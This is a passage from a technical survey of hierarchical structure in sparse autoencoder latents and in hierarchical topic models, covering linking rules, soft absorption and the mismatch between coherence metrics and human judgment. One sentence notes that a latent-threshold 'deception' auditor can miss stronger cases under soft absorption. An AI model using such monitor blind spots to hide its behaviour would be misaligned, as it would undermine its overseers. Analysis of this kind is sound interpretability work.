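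*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) counts a link between two latents as taxonomic if they share at least four of their top eight items. By this test, 95.2% of 3,409 links between a language model's latents were not taxonomic, and neither were 99.6% of another 916 links in the core of its graph. Most of these latents predicted where another would fire without being a kind of it. For example, one parent fires on words that open a sentence by framing it, such as "Although" and "Despite". Of the latents linked to it that were also examined as possible parents, only three were specialisations of it.

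However, the test is too strict for broad parents. If a latent for animals responds equally to eight species, its top eight items might include one of each, and no species' latent would share four of them. The true proportion of taxonomic links could therefore be well above 5%.

Coverage rules also miss real links. In a flat SAE with absorption, the "female names" latent doesn't fire on "Lily", so its coverage of the Lily latent is close to zero and the rule draws no link. The missing links will be concentrated among children common enough to have absorbed their parent.

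### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues propose that parent and child should also point in a common direction. They train a linear classifier to pick out the inputs on which the child fires, and take the classifier's weights as the true direction of the child's concept, $d_c^*$. With all directions at length one, the score is

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\;\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

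where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept. It is low for the ten children they tested under the dense latent, and for the party-names latent under "time". It is high for the two real time latents.

Parent-child links still require coverage, because matching on direction alone can give the wrong parent. The "Monday" latent's concept direction matches a latent for the fragments "Mon" and "Poly" slightly better than it matches the time latent. The fragment latent seems to represent numerical prefixes, and it resembles the "Monday" latent only because they share some tokens.

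The condition helps less with invented parents. Suppose the linear classifier is simply the difference between the average activation when the child fires and the average when it doesn't. "Bad weather" then scores 0.51 as the parent of "rain without wind". In the earlier hedging example, where a real parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, the true parent direction scores only 0.55. A classifier that maximises the margin between the two groups gives 0 in both cases. The score can screen out a parent that shares no direction with its child, but it doesn't establish that the network represents the parent separately.

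In the main comparison, the group trained dictionaries of about 24,600 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2. They sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary and counted a link as hierarchical if both latents were among the five that best matched the child's concept direction. Tree SAEs produced substantially more such links than flat, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. Tree SAEs still led when the group ignored the built-in tree and used masked cosine similarity, so the lead doesn't come only from the built-in links. But the group designed the Tree SAE to meet both conditions, so its lead shows that the design works as intended and is weaker evidence about whether the trees are right.

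On other measures, the Tree SAE was close to the Matryoshka SAE. Both had much less splitting and absorption than a flat SAE, and their latents were about equally easy to describe automatically. The Tree SAE did better with about 6,000 latents, and the two were similar with 49,000. Matching-pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstruction but had more absorption and splitting than flat ones.

Children of the same parent in the Tree SAE fired together less than 3% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that they represent different aspects of the parent. That pattern fits useful subdivisions, but unrelated children would show it too, just as features for "Monday" and "Republican" rarely fire on the same token.

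*HiPACE* takes its families from WordNet, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, so it doesn't need a linking rule. It then tests whether parent and child directions in the dictionary are related as expected. This makes false links less likely, but the method can only test families that people have already written down.

### What a hierarchy should satisfy

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy, each with a metric that doesn't require a list of correct answers.

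| Requirement | Metric |
|---|---|
| A latent has one meaning | Average similarity between the images that activate it, weighted by activation (the monosemanticity score) |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score |
| Siblings resemble one another | Average similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| A child implies its parent | Activation coverage |
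| A parent is at least as active as its child | Share of images activating both on which the parent's value is no lower |
| A parent usually appears with a child | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child is active |
| Parent and child rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's value and its most active child's, over images that activate any child |

The requirements build on one another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a parent's strength tracks its children's if the parent has no meaning. Someone exploring a model's concepts mainly needs the first three, but someone steering the model through a parent needs all seven.

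To check the metric, the group scored the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The child had a higher monosemanticity score than its parent in 94% of links, against 50% expected by chance, so a good hierarchy scores well on the metric.

But the metric can also give a bad parent a high score. It treats a latent as general if the images that activate it are unalike, and the images for a meaningless latent are unalike too. A noisy parent therefore counts as more abstract than any child with a clear meaning. "Bad weather" also passes, since rain and wind together are more varied than rain alone. It has perfect coverage, is never weaker than its children, and appears with one of them on two thirds of its inputs. Only the sibling metric detects the problem, because the activations for rain and wind are perpendicular.

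### Six designs on image data

Grandien and colleagues applied these metrics to six kinds of SAE: the flat TopK, nested-dictionary, nested-sparsity, matching-pursuit and H-SAE designs, and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. They trained each on image vectors from CLIP, from DINOv2, and from Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each dictionary had about 6,144 latents, and for evaluation they kept the 64 most active latents for each vector. The table shows the average number of groups found over three training runs, where a group is one parent and its children.

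| Design | Groups, CLIP | Groups, DINOv2 | Groups, Gemma 4 | Latents at the third level or deeper, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 225 | 124 | 25 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 168 | 91 | 107 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary | 99 | 51 | 52 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 1,372 | 586 | 525 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 361 | 361 | 361 | 0 |

The flat SAE's training loss didn't reward hierarchy, yet on CLIP the SAE yielded 225 groups, and its links scored well on specificity and sibling similarity. Tree-like results therefore don't require a nested loss, which weakens the version of the rival account that attributes the hierarchy entirely to nesting. The structure could still come from CLIP, from regularities in the photographs or from the linking rule.

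The nested dictionary produced fewer than half as many groups. This is surprising, because general latents with fewer gaps in their firing should have more links above 90% coverage. Its latents scored about the same as random ones on monosemanticity, and its links did no better than chance on specificity. Grandien and colleagues conclude that nesting reduced absorption but mostly confined joint firing to abstract latents. That would fit with how inner latents tend to make up most of the active latents.

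The training setup may have contributed, since the group left out the correction for permanently silent latents that Bussmann and colleagues include in their loss, although they also left it out of the flat SAE. It would help to know how many of the 99 parents are among the 96 latents in the innermost level. If few are, a latent's position in the dictionary is a poor guide to its position in the tree.

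Nested sparsity was the only design whose CLIP hierarchy went clearly beyond two levels. Because its budgets run up to the whole dictionary, training allows a parent and several descendants to fire together, but it also allows duplicates. Of the roughly 3,300 latents in the graph, about 1,700 overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning that both are active on more than half of the images that activate either one. Children at the second level are clearly more specific than their parents, but specificity changes little below that. Much of the extra depth may therefore consist of near-copies.

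The H-SAE has perfect coverage by construction, but its latents scored close to random on monosemanticity. In almost every link, the child was *less* specific than its parent. For example, one parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution and another to kitchens and living rooms, but their children had no clear connection to either theme. The researchers attribute the problem more to the children's lack of meaning than to the form of the tree.

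The matching-pursuit SAE's links on CLIP depended heavily on the linking rule. It had no links under the weighted-coverage rule, while under masked cosine similarity 504 of its latents had links. But the parents in those links fired on only 12% of their children's images, and only 3% of the links had the more specific latent as the child. Since the original form of masked cosine similarity has no direction, many of these links may have the parent and child reversed. For the other designs, changing the rule or the threshold altered the graphs, but the main comparisons still held.

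### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent stops firing when the child fires. Grandien and colleagues describe a milder form, soft absorption, in which both fire but the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. Coverage can't detect soft absorption because the parent's activation never reaches zero.

A small example shows how it can happen with no loss of accuracy. Suppose the parent and child features have perpendicular directions *p* and *c*, and the child latent's decoder direction includes some of the parent's, making it 0.6*p* + 0.8*c*. The parent feature is always present at strength 1, while the child's strength varies.

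| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| *p* + 0.4*c* | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *p* + 0.8*c* | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both rows reconstruct the activation exactly. The parent feature hasn't changed, but its latent has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4 because the child latent now supplies more of the parent's direction. An auditor who flagged any activation whose "deception" latent exceeded 0.5 would miss the second row, where the specific kind of deception is stronger.

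The image SAEs show the same pattern. The average correlation between parents and their most active children was positive for every design with a graph, but it was negative in many groups within each design. Latents fired together more consistently in both Matryoshka designs than in the flat SAE, but the problem remained. In the H-SAE, parents always fire when their children do, but their activation strengths were also poorly correlated.

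Some of this may not come from the dictionary. An image can show an egg clearly but leave it uncertain whether a chicken laid it, and Grandien and colleagues accept that the child should sometimes be stronger. They also centred and normalised the image vectors before training. If this gave every vector the same length, a stronger child component would leave less room for the parent's, and even a faithful dictionary would show some negative correlation. Artificial data with known strengths could separate these causes.

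### Whether SAE training is to blame

Grandien and colleagues found similar trends with all three encoders. They take this as a strong indication that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained, provided the vectors contain enough information for a hierarchy.

These trends vary by model. The flat SAE has more than twice as many groups as the nested dictionary on CLIP, but half as many on Gemma 4. On DINOv2, about 12% of the flat SAE's linked latents are at the third level or deeper, compared with 16% for nested sparsity. That gap is much larger on CLIP (4% against 34%) and Gemma 4 (3% against 20%).

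A weakness that appears in every SAE design with every encoder could have causes other than the SAEs, whereas a difference in scores between two SAEs trained on the same vectors must come from the SAEs themselves. All three encoders learned from natural images and may organise them in similarly untidy ways. The linking rule and the metrics were also the same throughout, so a fault in either would look like a stable trend. Artificial data provide better evidence that training is at fault, because ordinary sparsity still produces absorption when the data contain a known hierarchy.

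Similar counts from different training runs don't show that the hierarchy is stable, either. The flat SAE's count of 225 groups on CLIP varied by about 16 between runs, but two runs could each find 225 groups with different parents.

All of these results concern images. Gemma 4 is a language model, but its vectors came from image patches, and text may have a different hierarchy. The main results also depend on a single method of building the graph, except for the H-SAE, which has a built-in tree. No people judged the hierarchies, so a person might not find a high-scoring tree sensible.

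Wittenmayer and colleagues had people rate links drawn by the same basic rule. Raters saw images for two latents and judged how closely the latents were related, answering "mostly" or "fully" for most pairs. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a high rating to one of the random pairs mixed in, which removes careless raters but also people who see connections easily. Raters judged only relatedness, so a link with parent and child swapped could score just as well.

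To check the links' direction, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge 1,000 linked pairs. It found a consistent meaning for both latents in 727 pairs and a clear direction in 376 of those. That direction matched the graph's in 300 pairs, or 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of the links sampled.

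## What topic models showed about induced hierarchies

Researchers have been learning trees of topics from text since 2003. Their models describe word counts instead of activation vectors, but the trees raise the same question of how much of the hierarchy comes from the data and how much from the model.

### From a list of topics to a tree

Most topic models extend latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. LDA treats each document as if a random process had generated it. The process first draws the document's mixture of topics, such as 70% genetics and 30% statistics. For each word, it then picks a topic in those proportions and picks a word from that topic's distribution over words. A computer can then estimate, from the documents alone, which topics and mixtures probably produced them. LDA's topics form a flat list, and nothing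 in the model makes one more general than another.

Blei, Griffiths and colleagues put the topics on a tree in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*. Their model, hierarchical LDA (hLDA), generates a document in four steps, here for a tree with three levels:

1. Start at the root topic, which every document shares.
2. Choose one of the root's children, then one of that child's children.
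3. Draw the proportions of the document's words that will come from each of these three topics.
4. For each word, pick a level in those proportions and a word from the topic at that level.

The rule for choosing branches is the nested Chinese restaurant process, in which documents choose branches as customers choose tables. When the *n*th document reaches a topic, it follows an existing branch *i*, which $n_i$ earlier documents took, or starts a new one, with these probabilities:

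$$P(\text{branch } i) = \frac{n_i}{\gamma + n - 1}, \qquad P(\text{new branch}) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n - 1}$$

If γ = 1 and four documents have already arrived, three on one branch and one on another, the fifth joins the larger branch with probability 3/5, joins the smaller one with probability 1/5, and starts a new one with probability 1/5. The number of branches can therefore grow with the collection, though larger branches attract more documents. The process is nested because each branch leads to another set of branches, where the same rule applies.

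To fit the model, an algorithm repeatedly revises each document's path and each word's level. It favours paths that many other documents take and whose topics predict the document's words well. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) shows the result for an abstract about sending the maximum flow through a network. The algorithm assigned "the" and "by" to the root, "algorithms" to the middle level, and "flow" and "vertex" to the lowest. The algorithm built the whole tree from 536 unlabelled abstracts in a computer science journal, and the branches below the root separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking.

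### Why common words collect at the root

The most probable words at the root of that tree include "the", "of", "or" and "and", so the root doesn't represent a broad subject such as computer science. Blei and colleagues explain that every path includes the root and that the model tends to draw many words from it, so the best root contains words useful in every document.

A small example shows why a more meaningful root would fit worse. Suppose every document takes half its words from the root and half from one topic below it. Computing documents contain "the" and "network" in equal numbers, and biology documents contain "the" and "protein" in equal numbers. If the root holds "the" and the lower topics hold "network" and "protein", each word in a document has a probability of 1/2, so a particular four-word document has a probability of 1/16. If the root instead covers science in general, with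 "network" and "protein" equally likely, the lower topics hold "the". Each "network" in a computing document then has a probability of only 1/4, because half of the root's probability goes to "protein". A particular four-word document with two of each word has a probability of 1/64.

A topic in the middle of an hLDA tree holds the vocabulary shared by the documents that pass through it. It does not summarise its children, as Blei and colleagues state, and its top words are distinct from theirs, so a link in the tree doesn't mean "is a kind of". Blei and colleagues expect general topics near the root because the model creates statistical pressure to put them there. The rival account of nested dictionaries similarly attributes general-looking inner latents to the loss, but the hLDA researchers presented the pressure as part of the design.

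The pressure favors widely used words, but wide use is an imperfect measure of generality. Liang and Deng (2025), in *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis*, describe earlier findings that hLDA can place a general word too low if it is rare and a specific word too high if it is frequent. A nested dictionary can similarly give an inner place to a child that is much stronger than its parent. Liang and Deng correct hLDA's error by adding a measure of each word's generality to the fitting procedure. The resulting levels may make more sense, but they are no longer evidence that word use alone contains that ordering.

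### What the user chooses

The original hLDA has a fixed depth. The 2007 version allows unlimited depth in principle, but Blei and colleagues cut it to three levels for the trees they published. They also chose settings that spread the upper topics over more words than the lower ones and made documents take more of their words from the upper levels. These settings built in part of the order from general to specific before they fitted the model.

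The settings also affect the number of topics. A collection of 1,272 psychology abstracts produced 52 topics, and one of 12,913 abstracts from across the sciences produced 56. The researchers lowered γ for the larger collection to keep the tree to a reasonable size, so the similar counts don't show that the two collections are similarly varied. They suggest that someone exploring a collection might try various settings to find a tree that suits their needs. That is sensible for browsing, but a tree chosen this way is weaker evidence of how the collection is organised.

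hLDA gives each document a single path, which is a strong restriction. An article about the politics of health care uses words from both medicine and politics, but hLDA must place it on one branch. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues) keeps the tree but lets each word follow its own path, so the article can use both branches.

Pachinko allocation, which Li and McCallum introduced in 2006, replaces the tree with a graph in which a topic can have several parents. Each higher-level topic is a distribution over the topics one level down, and for each word the model picks a topic at each level until it reaches an ordinary topic. "Stanford" could then fall under both "Bay Area" and "universities", whereas the hierarchical SAE would need a second "Stanford" latent. But the user has to supply the structure of the graph in advance.

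Each of these models produces its own kind of structure from any collection. hLDA gives every topic below the root exactly one parent, even if a graph would fit the subject matter better. The model's design guarantees one parent per topic, just as gating children by their parents guarantees perfect activation coverage in a dictionary, so neither result is a discovery.

### Recovering a tree that exists

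In their original paper, Blei and colleagues tested hLDA on 50 collections of artificial documents generated from each of five known three-level trees. Depending on the tree, the algorithm recovered the exact structure in 30% to 70% of the collections and came within one leaf of it in 70% to 88%. The test was favourable because hLDA itself generated the documents, so its assumptions were true.

In their later paper, Blei and colleagues report ten more simulations, with topics that were probably very different from one another. The algorithm recovered eight trees exactly. In one of the two failures, the wrong tree was more probable than the true one given the documents, so a more thorough search would not have helped. They attribute this to the limited amount of data. More data would not fix the hedging in a nested dictionary, though, because the tilted latent would still have the lower average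 loss.

hLDA also predicted real text, unseen computer science abstracts, better than LDA did with a similar number of topics. Blei and colleagues take this as a sign that the hierarchy captures real statistical structure. But they had left in words such as "the" and "of", which appeared throughout LDA's topics. They didn't test a flat model with one extra topic for common words, which might have closed much of the gap. The result is therefore good evidence for a shared vocabulary but weaker evidence for the tree of topics beneath it.

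### Two trees from one newspaper

In *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) fitted their own latent tree model and Paisley and colleagues' nested hierarchical Dirichlet process to 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The latent tree model records only whether each word appears in an article. Its lowest hidden variables capture groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "nasa", "space", "shuttle" and "mission", and its higher variables capture which groups tend to appear together.

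The two models organised business news differently:

| | Latent tree model | Nested hierarchical Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the business coverage | Two topics: "economy, stock, economic, market, dollar" and "companies, company, firm, industry, incentive" | One topic: "company, business, million, companies, money" |
| Labour unions | Under "currency, minimum, expand, expansion, wage", within the economy topic | Directly under the company topic |
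| Particular industries | Insurance, drugs, and oil and gas, under the companies topic | Airlines and cars, under "percent, stock, market, analyst, quarter" |

Chen and colleagues knew of no metric for the quality of a hierarchy, so they compared the two trees by hand. They considered their own tree more meaningful and the other one mixed up.

Some of the differences follow from the designs. The nested process needed a structure in advance, and the researchers gave it three levels, while the latent tree model ended up with five levels of hidden variables. The latent tree model also allows each word in only one branch. This is a problem for a word like "network", because neural networks and social networks belong in different branches. The researchers address this by treating common phrases as single words.

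The latent tree model was much better at predicting which words appear in unseen articles. However, this can't show that its tree is the right way up. For two linked hidden variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the rules of probability give

$$P(Z_1)\,P(Z_2 \mid Z_1) = P(Z_2)\,P(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$$

$Z_1$ is the parent on the left side and $Z_2$ is the parent on the right, but the probability of any set of articles is the same either way. Chen and colleagues note that no data can identify the root of such a model or the direction of its links. They point the links downwards because their algorithm builds the model in layers from the words up. Although these layers come from the algorithm, they are a reasonable guide to reading the tree.

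Despite their disagreement, both trees place a topic about the economy beside one about the stock market, under a broader business heading. Because the models' assumptions differ so much, this shared grouping probably reflects the newspaper's content. The position of labour unions, however, could easily be a product of either model.

### Unrelated children, repeated parents and repeated siblings

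Later models used neural networks and ran faster on large collections, but their trees still had obvious faults. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe three in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*. In one tree, a topic about the army had child topics about game music and schools (low affinity). In another, a parent topic about image segmentation had child topics that were just as broad (low rationality) and that repeated each other (low diversity).

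They measured these faults with four scores. Parent-child coherence is positive if the words of a parent topic and its child occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. The other three scores measure diversity. They equal 1 when topics share none of their top words and fall as topics share more. The table compares seven earlier models with the group's own model, TraCo, on *New York Times* articles.

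| Score | Seven earlier models | TraCo |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-child coherence | −0.450 to −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Parent-child diversity | 0.501 to 0.816 | 0.946 |
| Sibling diversity | 0.193 to 0.756 | 0.946 |
| Diversity between a parent and other topics' children | 0.479 to 0.984 | 0.998 |

Across five collections, 31 of the 35 coherence scores for the earlier models were negative, so most of these trees linked topics whose words appeared together less often than expected by chance. TraCo had the best coherence on every collection, but its score was slightly negative on the *Times*, and its highest score, on Wikipedia articles, was only 0.167.

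TraCo makes two changes. The first treats the links between levels as a transport problem. Each lower topic has a fixed amount of weight to send upwards, with a larger penalty for sending it to more distant topics, and each upper topic can receive only a limited share. The solution with the lowest total penalty gives most lower topics one nearby parent and prevents too many from sharing the same parent. Training then pulls each lower topic closer to its parent. This keeps the tree balanced, but it would probably also discourage a lopsided tree even if the collection really was lopsided.

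The second change in TraCo requires each level to reconstruct the document by itself, much as each level of a nested dictionary must reconstruct the activation. In some earlier models, upper topics were just weighted sums of the lowest ones, which tended to make the levels equally detailed. The change also supplies each level with the top words of adjacent levels, so the level's own topics are less likely to repeat those words.

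Removing either change had a large effect. Without the transport step, coherence on Wikipedia fell from 0.167 to −0.286 and sibling diversity from 0.960 to 0.452. Without the second change, parent-child diversity on a collection of language-processing papers fell from 0.932 to 0.795. The collections stayed the same, so these differences came entirely from the training objective. The better trees could still be accurate, since a good objective may find structure that a bad one misses. But TraCo's training directly encourages related parents and children with different words, so high scores on those measures mainly show that the training worked. Its topics were also better for sorting articles into known categories. That evidence is more independent, but it supports the topics more than the links between them.

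The scores also don't measure whether a parent topic is more general than its child, which is the main property of a hierarchy. Parent-child coherence and diversity stay the same if the two swap places, so a topic about dogs with a child about animals would score as well as the correct arrangement. Wu and colleagues treat related topics with different words as evidence that the child is more specific, but topics about tennis and golf would also fit that description, and neither is more specific than the other.

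Some recent work uses a hierarchy that people have already defined. In *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) give every topic a predefined label, such as "biochemistry", and train the topics to respect the known links between labels. One of their collections has 7 broad scientific fields and 33 narrower ones, and the model learns the words that describe each field. Using known links avoids most of the uncertainty about them, but this method can't reveal a hierarchy that nobody has written down.

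### Checking a model's assumptions

A tree can score well even if the model that produced it describes the documents badly. *Posterior Predictive Checks* (Blei, 2011) divides model building into estimation, criticism and revision, where criticism means checking the fitted model against data. One such check is to generate artificial data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar.

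Mimno and Blei, in *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, applied this method to 543,112 speeches from the British House of Commons between 1830 and 1891. A topic model assumes that once we know which topic a word came from, nothing else about the document affects which word it is. The date of a speech may affect how much it concerns ships, but it shouldn't affect which words the ships topic supplies. For topic *k*, word *w* and time period *t*, Mimno and Blei measured violations of this assumption with mutual information:

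$$MI(w,t \mid k) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t} P(w,t \mid k)\,\log\frac{P(w \mid t,k)}{P(w \mid k)}$$

The mutual information between word and period is zero if the topic's words have the same distribution in every period. Suppose a topic contains only the words "wooden" and "iron" and supplies 100 words in each of two periods, with "wooden" accounting for 80 in the first and 20 in the second. The mutual information is about 0.19. Some of this could be chance, so we redraw each period's 100 words from the topic's overall distribution, which is half "wooden" and half "iron". Repeating this many times gives an average mutual information of about 0.0025. The original value is far too high for the words to have the same distribution in both periods.

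The real speeches showed the same pattern. One topic's top words were "ships", "vessels", "admiralty", "iron", "ship" and "navy". The words that departed most from the assumption were "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden", because the navy replaced wooden ships with ironclads during those years. A chart of this topic's frequency would show how much Parliament talked about ships but not how what it said about them changed. *Words Alone* warns historians and literary scholars about this problem.

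In a model with 300 topics, the real values were on average about 80 standard deviations above the simulated ones. But the simulated values were about 81% as large as the real ones, so most of the measured association would have appeared even if the assumption were true. The assumption was certainly violated, though only modestly for many topics. Mimno and Blei also found that the size of the violation varied greatly between topics, which is a good reason to report the check for each topic instead of approving or rejecting the whole model.

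A similar check could test the links in a tree by comparing branches instead of time periods. In hLDA, a networking topic should supply the same mix of words to documents on its verification and queuing branches. If "protocol" came mostly from one branch and "delay" from the other, the parent would be a blend of two subjects rather than their shared vocabulary. Soft absorption in SAEs is a comparable failure because the parent's behavior also depends on the child.

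### The sparse autoencoder as a topic model

The link between topic models and SAEs is partly mathematical. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) adapts LDA to embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts or images. In its model, an embedding is the sum of many contributions plus random noise. Each contribution comes from one topic drawn from the document's topic mixture, and has a random positive strength and a direction close to that topic's own.

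They then derive the SAE loss by asking which topic weights are most probable for a given embedding. The derivation makes three assumptions:

- Each embedding has a very large number of very small contributions.
- All contributions from a topic point exactly along that topic's direction.
- The topics' total strengths are independent of one another once the document's mixture is known.

Let *W* contain the topic directions, *a* the non-negative topic weights and σ² the variance of the noise. Girrbach and Akata also give the total strength an exponential distribution with rate β, so that large totals are rare, and treat all mixtures as equally likely. The most probable weights then minimise

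$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the standard SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β and no decoder bias. The reconstruction error comes from the assumption about noise, and the sparsity penalty from the assumption that large totals are rare. A similar derivation covers SAEs that fix the number of active latents.

The weakest step in the derivation involves κ, a parameter that controls how closely an embedding's actual topic weights follow the document's mixture. The derivation treats the weights and the mixture as equal, which is accurate when κ is large, but later sets κ to 1 to obtain the SAE penalty. At that value, the weights can be very different from the mixture. The SAE loss therefore matches a simplified topic model exactly, but that model isn't a true limit of the one Girrbach and Akata started with.

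The assumptions about independence and mixtures matter most for hierarchies. If every corgi is a dog, the weights for "corgi" and "dog" must be related. The mixtures could in principle represent this relationship, but the derivation treats all mixtures as equally likely, so those in which "dog" accompanies "corgi" are no more probable than the others. Under these assumptions, one latent that combines "dog" and "corgi" is a more probable explanation of a corgi than two separate latents, which is absorption described in terms of probability.

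The derivation covers flat SAEs, but we can read a nested loss in the same way. Each squared error corresponds to an assumption about noise, so adding the errors of five levels treats one activation vector as five separate observations, the first generated by the innermost latents alone, the second by a larger set, and so on. These are really five competing accounts of how the same vector arose. The assumption that a few early latents could have produced the whole vector is built into the model, as the shared root is built into hLDA. Low error at the inner level supports that assumption only as an approximation.

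One limit of the analogy counts against nested dictionaries, which can invent a parent by averaging its supposed children in a way that hLDA can't. The science root fitted badly because probabilities can't be negative, so if hLDA's root predicts "protein" in a computing document, no lower topic can cancel the mistake. SAE latents can cancel one another. The invented "bad weather" latent adds wind to every rainy input, and an outer latent then subtracts it.

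The comparison with topic models is also limited because a topic model only has to describe its documents well, whereas researchers usually train an SAE on activations to learn about the network that produced them.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE latents are better understood as themes in data than as directions for steering a model. Their tool groups the latents into as many topics as the user wants and accounts for common words with a separate background distribution, whereas in hLDA the root ended up accounting for them. This is a good use of SAEs for exploring a dataset. But the derivation can't show that latents are unsuitable for steering, because it takes the vectors as given and doesn't cover how the network uses them. The first-letter experiment on the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B suggests that at least some SAE directions do matter to the computation. The derivation does show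 that a low loss isn't evidence that they matter, because a good topic model of the same vectors would have a low loss too.

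## Coherence metrics and human judgment

In 2009, researchers found that a topic model can fit its data well and still be hard for people to understand. They began to score topics automatically, hoping that the scores would agree with human readers, but for newer models the agreement has been poor. Nested dictionaries have the same problem, because researchers score latents in similar ways and have seldom asked people to judge a hierarchy.

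### From prediction to coherence

Early researchers usually judged a topic model by its held-out likelihood, the probability it gives to documents that weren't used to fit it. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues compared this measure with how people did on two tasks. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's most probable words plus an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and tries to spot it. This should be easy if the topic has a clear theme. In topic intrusion, a person sees a document and several topics, and tries to pick the one that doesn't fit.

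*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example word intrusion question with the words "painting", "paintings", "casualties", "painter", "literary" and "poems". Most people would probably choose "casualties" as the intruder.

Chang and colleagues ran their tasks on models of Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. The models that predicted unseen text better, as measured by held-out likelihood, tended to have topics that people found less clear. For example, an hLDA root full of words such as "the" and "of" improves prediction but doesn't describe a subject.

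Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers wanted an automatic substitute. A coherence metric scores a topic by how often its top words occur together in a reference collection of text. The most common one uses normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words is

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short passages, often ten words long, that contain the first word, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. The numerator compares how often the words appear together with how often they would by chance. The denominator rescales the score to −1 for words that never appear together, 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for words that appear only together.

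Suppose that out of 10,000 passages, "storm" appears in 100, "hurricane" in 50 and both in 20. If the words occurred independently, the expected number of passages containing both would be 0.5, so they appear together 40 times as often as expected. Their NPMI is log 40 divided by −log 0.002, or 3.69/6.21, which is about 0.59. A topic's score is usually the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, which means 45 pairs for ten words.

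Another common metric, $C_V$, gives each of a topic's top words a list of NPMI-based scores with all the topic's top words, usually computed over passages of 110 words. It then measures how closely each word's list matches the list for the whole topic and averages the results.

In 2014, Jey Han Lau and colleagues found that some coherence metrics correlated with human ratings and intrusion results, especially when they averaged the scores over all of a model's topics. Researchers took this as justification for dropping human evaluation. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence than earlier models, and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them. Only about a quarter stated which reference collection they had used, although the choice affects the scores.

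Lau and colleagues had tested only older models such as LDA. Many neural models start from word vectors, which already encode which words tend to appear together. Such a model could get a high NPMI even if its topics described the documents badly, because NPMI is also based on how often words appear together.

### How the scores and the readers came apart

To test whether coherence metrics still matched human judgment, Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the versions with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen crowdworkers then judged each sampled topic, either by looking for an intruder among six words or by rating on a three-point scale how related the top ten words were.

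D-VAE, a neural model, was clearly the best by NPMI, and LDA came second. The human results had no clear winner, since D-VAE did better on word intrusion but LDA did better on the ratings.

Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference collection. Each person's scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the mean of everyone else's. NPMI therefore gives some indication of how people will score a topic, but a much weaker one than another person's score does.

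Hoyle and colleagues also measured how often the metrics would mislead someone choosing between two models. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the same pool of 150 and treated each set as the output of a different model. When a metric showed a significant difference between the sets, people's scores showed no matching difference in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the metric and the data. The metrics also missed many differences that appeared in people's scores.

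This test is hard because two random samples from one pool should be fairly similar. A metric would probably make fewer mistakes when one model is far better than the other. But new topic models often beat old ones by small margins, so the test is close to how researchers use these metrics.

The mismatch arises partly because NPMI gives high scores to rare words that nearly always appear together. Suppose two terms from the study of fungi each appear in 5 of the 10,000 passages, and together in 4. Their NPMI is 0.94. If "city" appears in 500 passages, "mayor" in 100 and both in 30, their NPMI is only 0.31, although far more readers would see the connection.

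One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "outst". Its NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. An LDA topic containing "city", "mayor", "county" and "governor" had an NPMI of 0.09, and everyone who saw it found the intruder word. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA but only 70% for D-VAE. D-VAE's human scores improved when Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who didn't know the words, but the metrics still exaggerated the differences between models.

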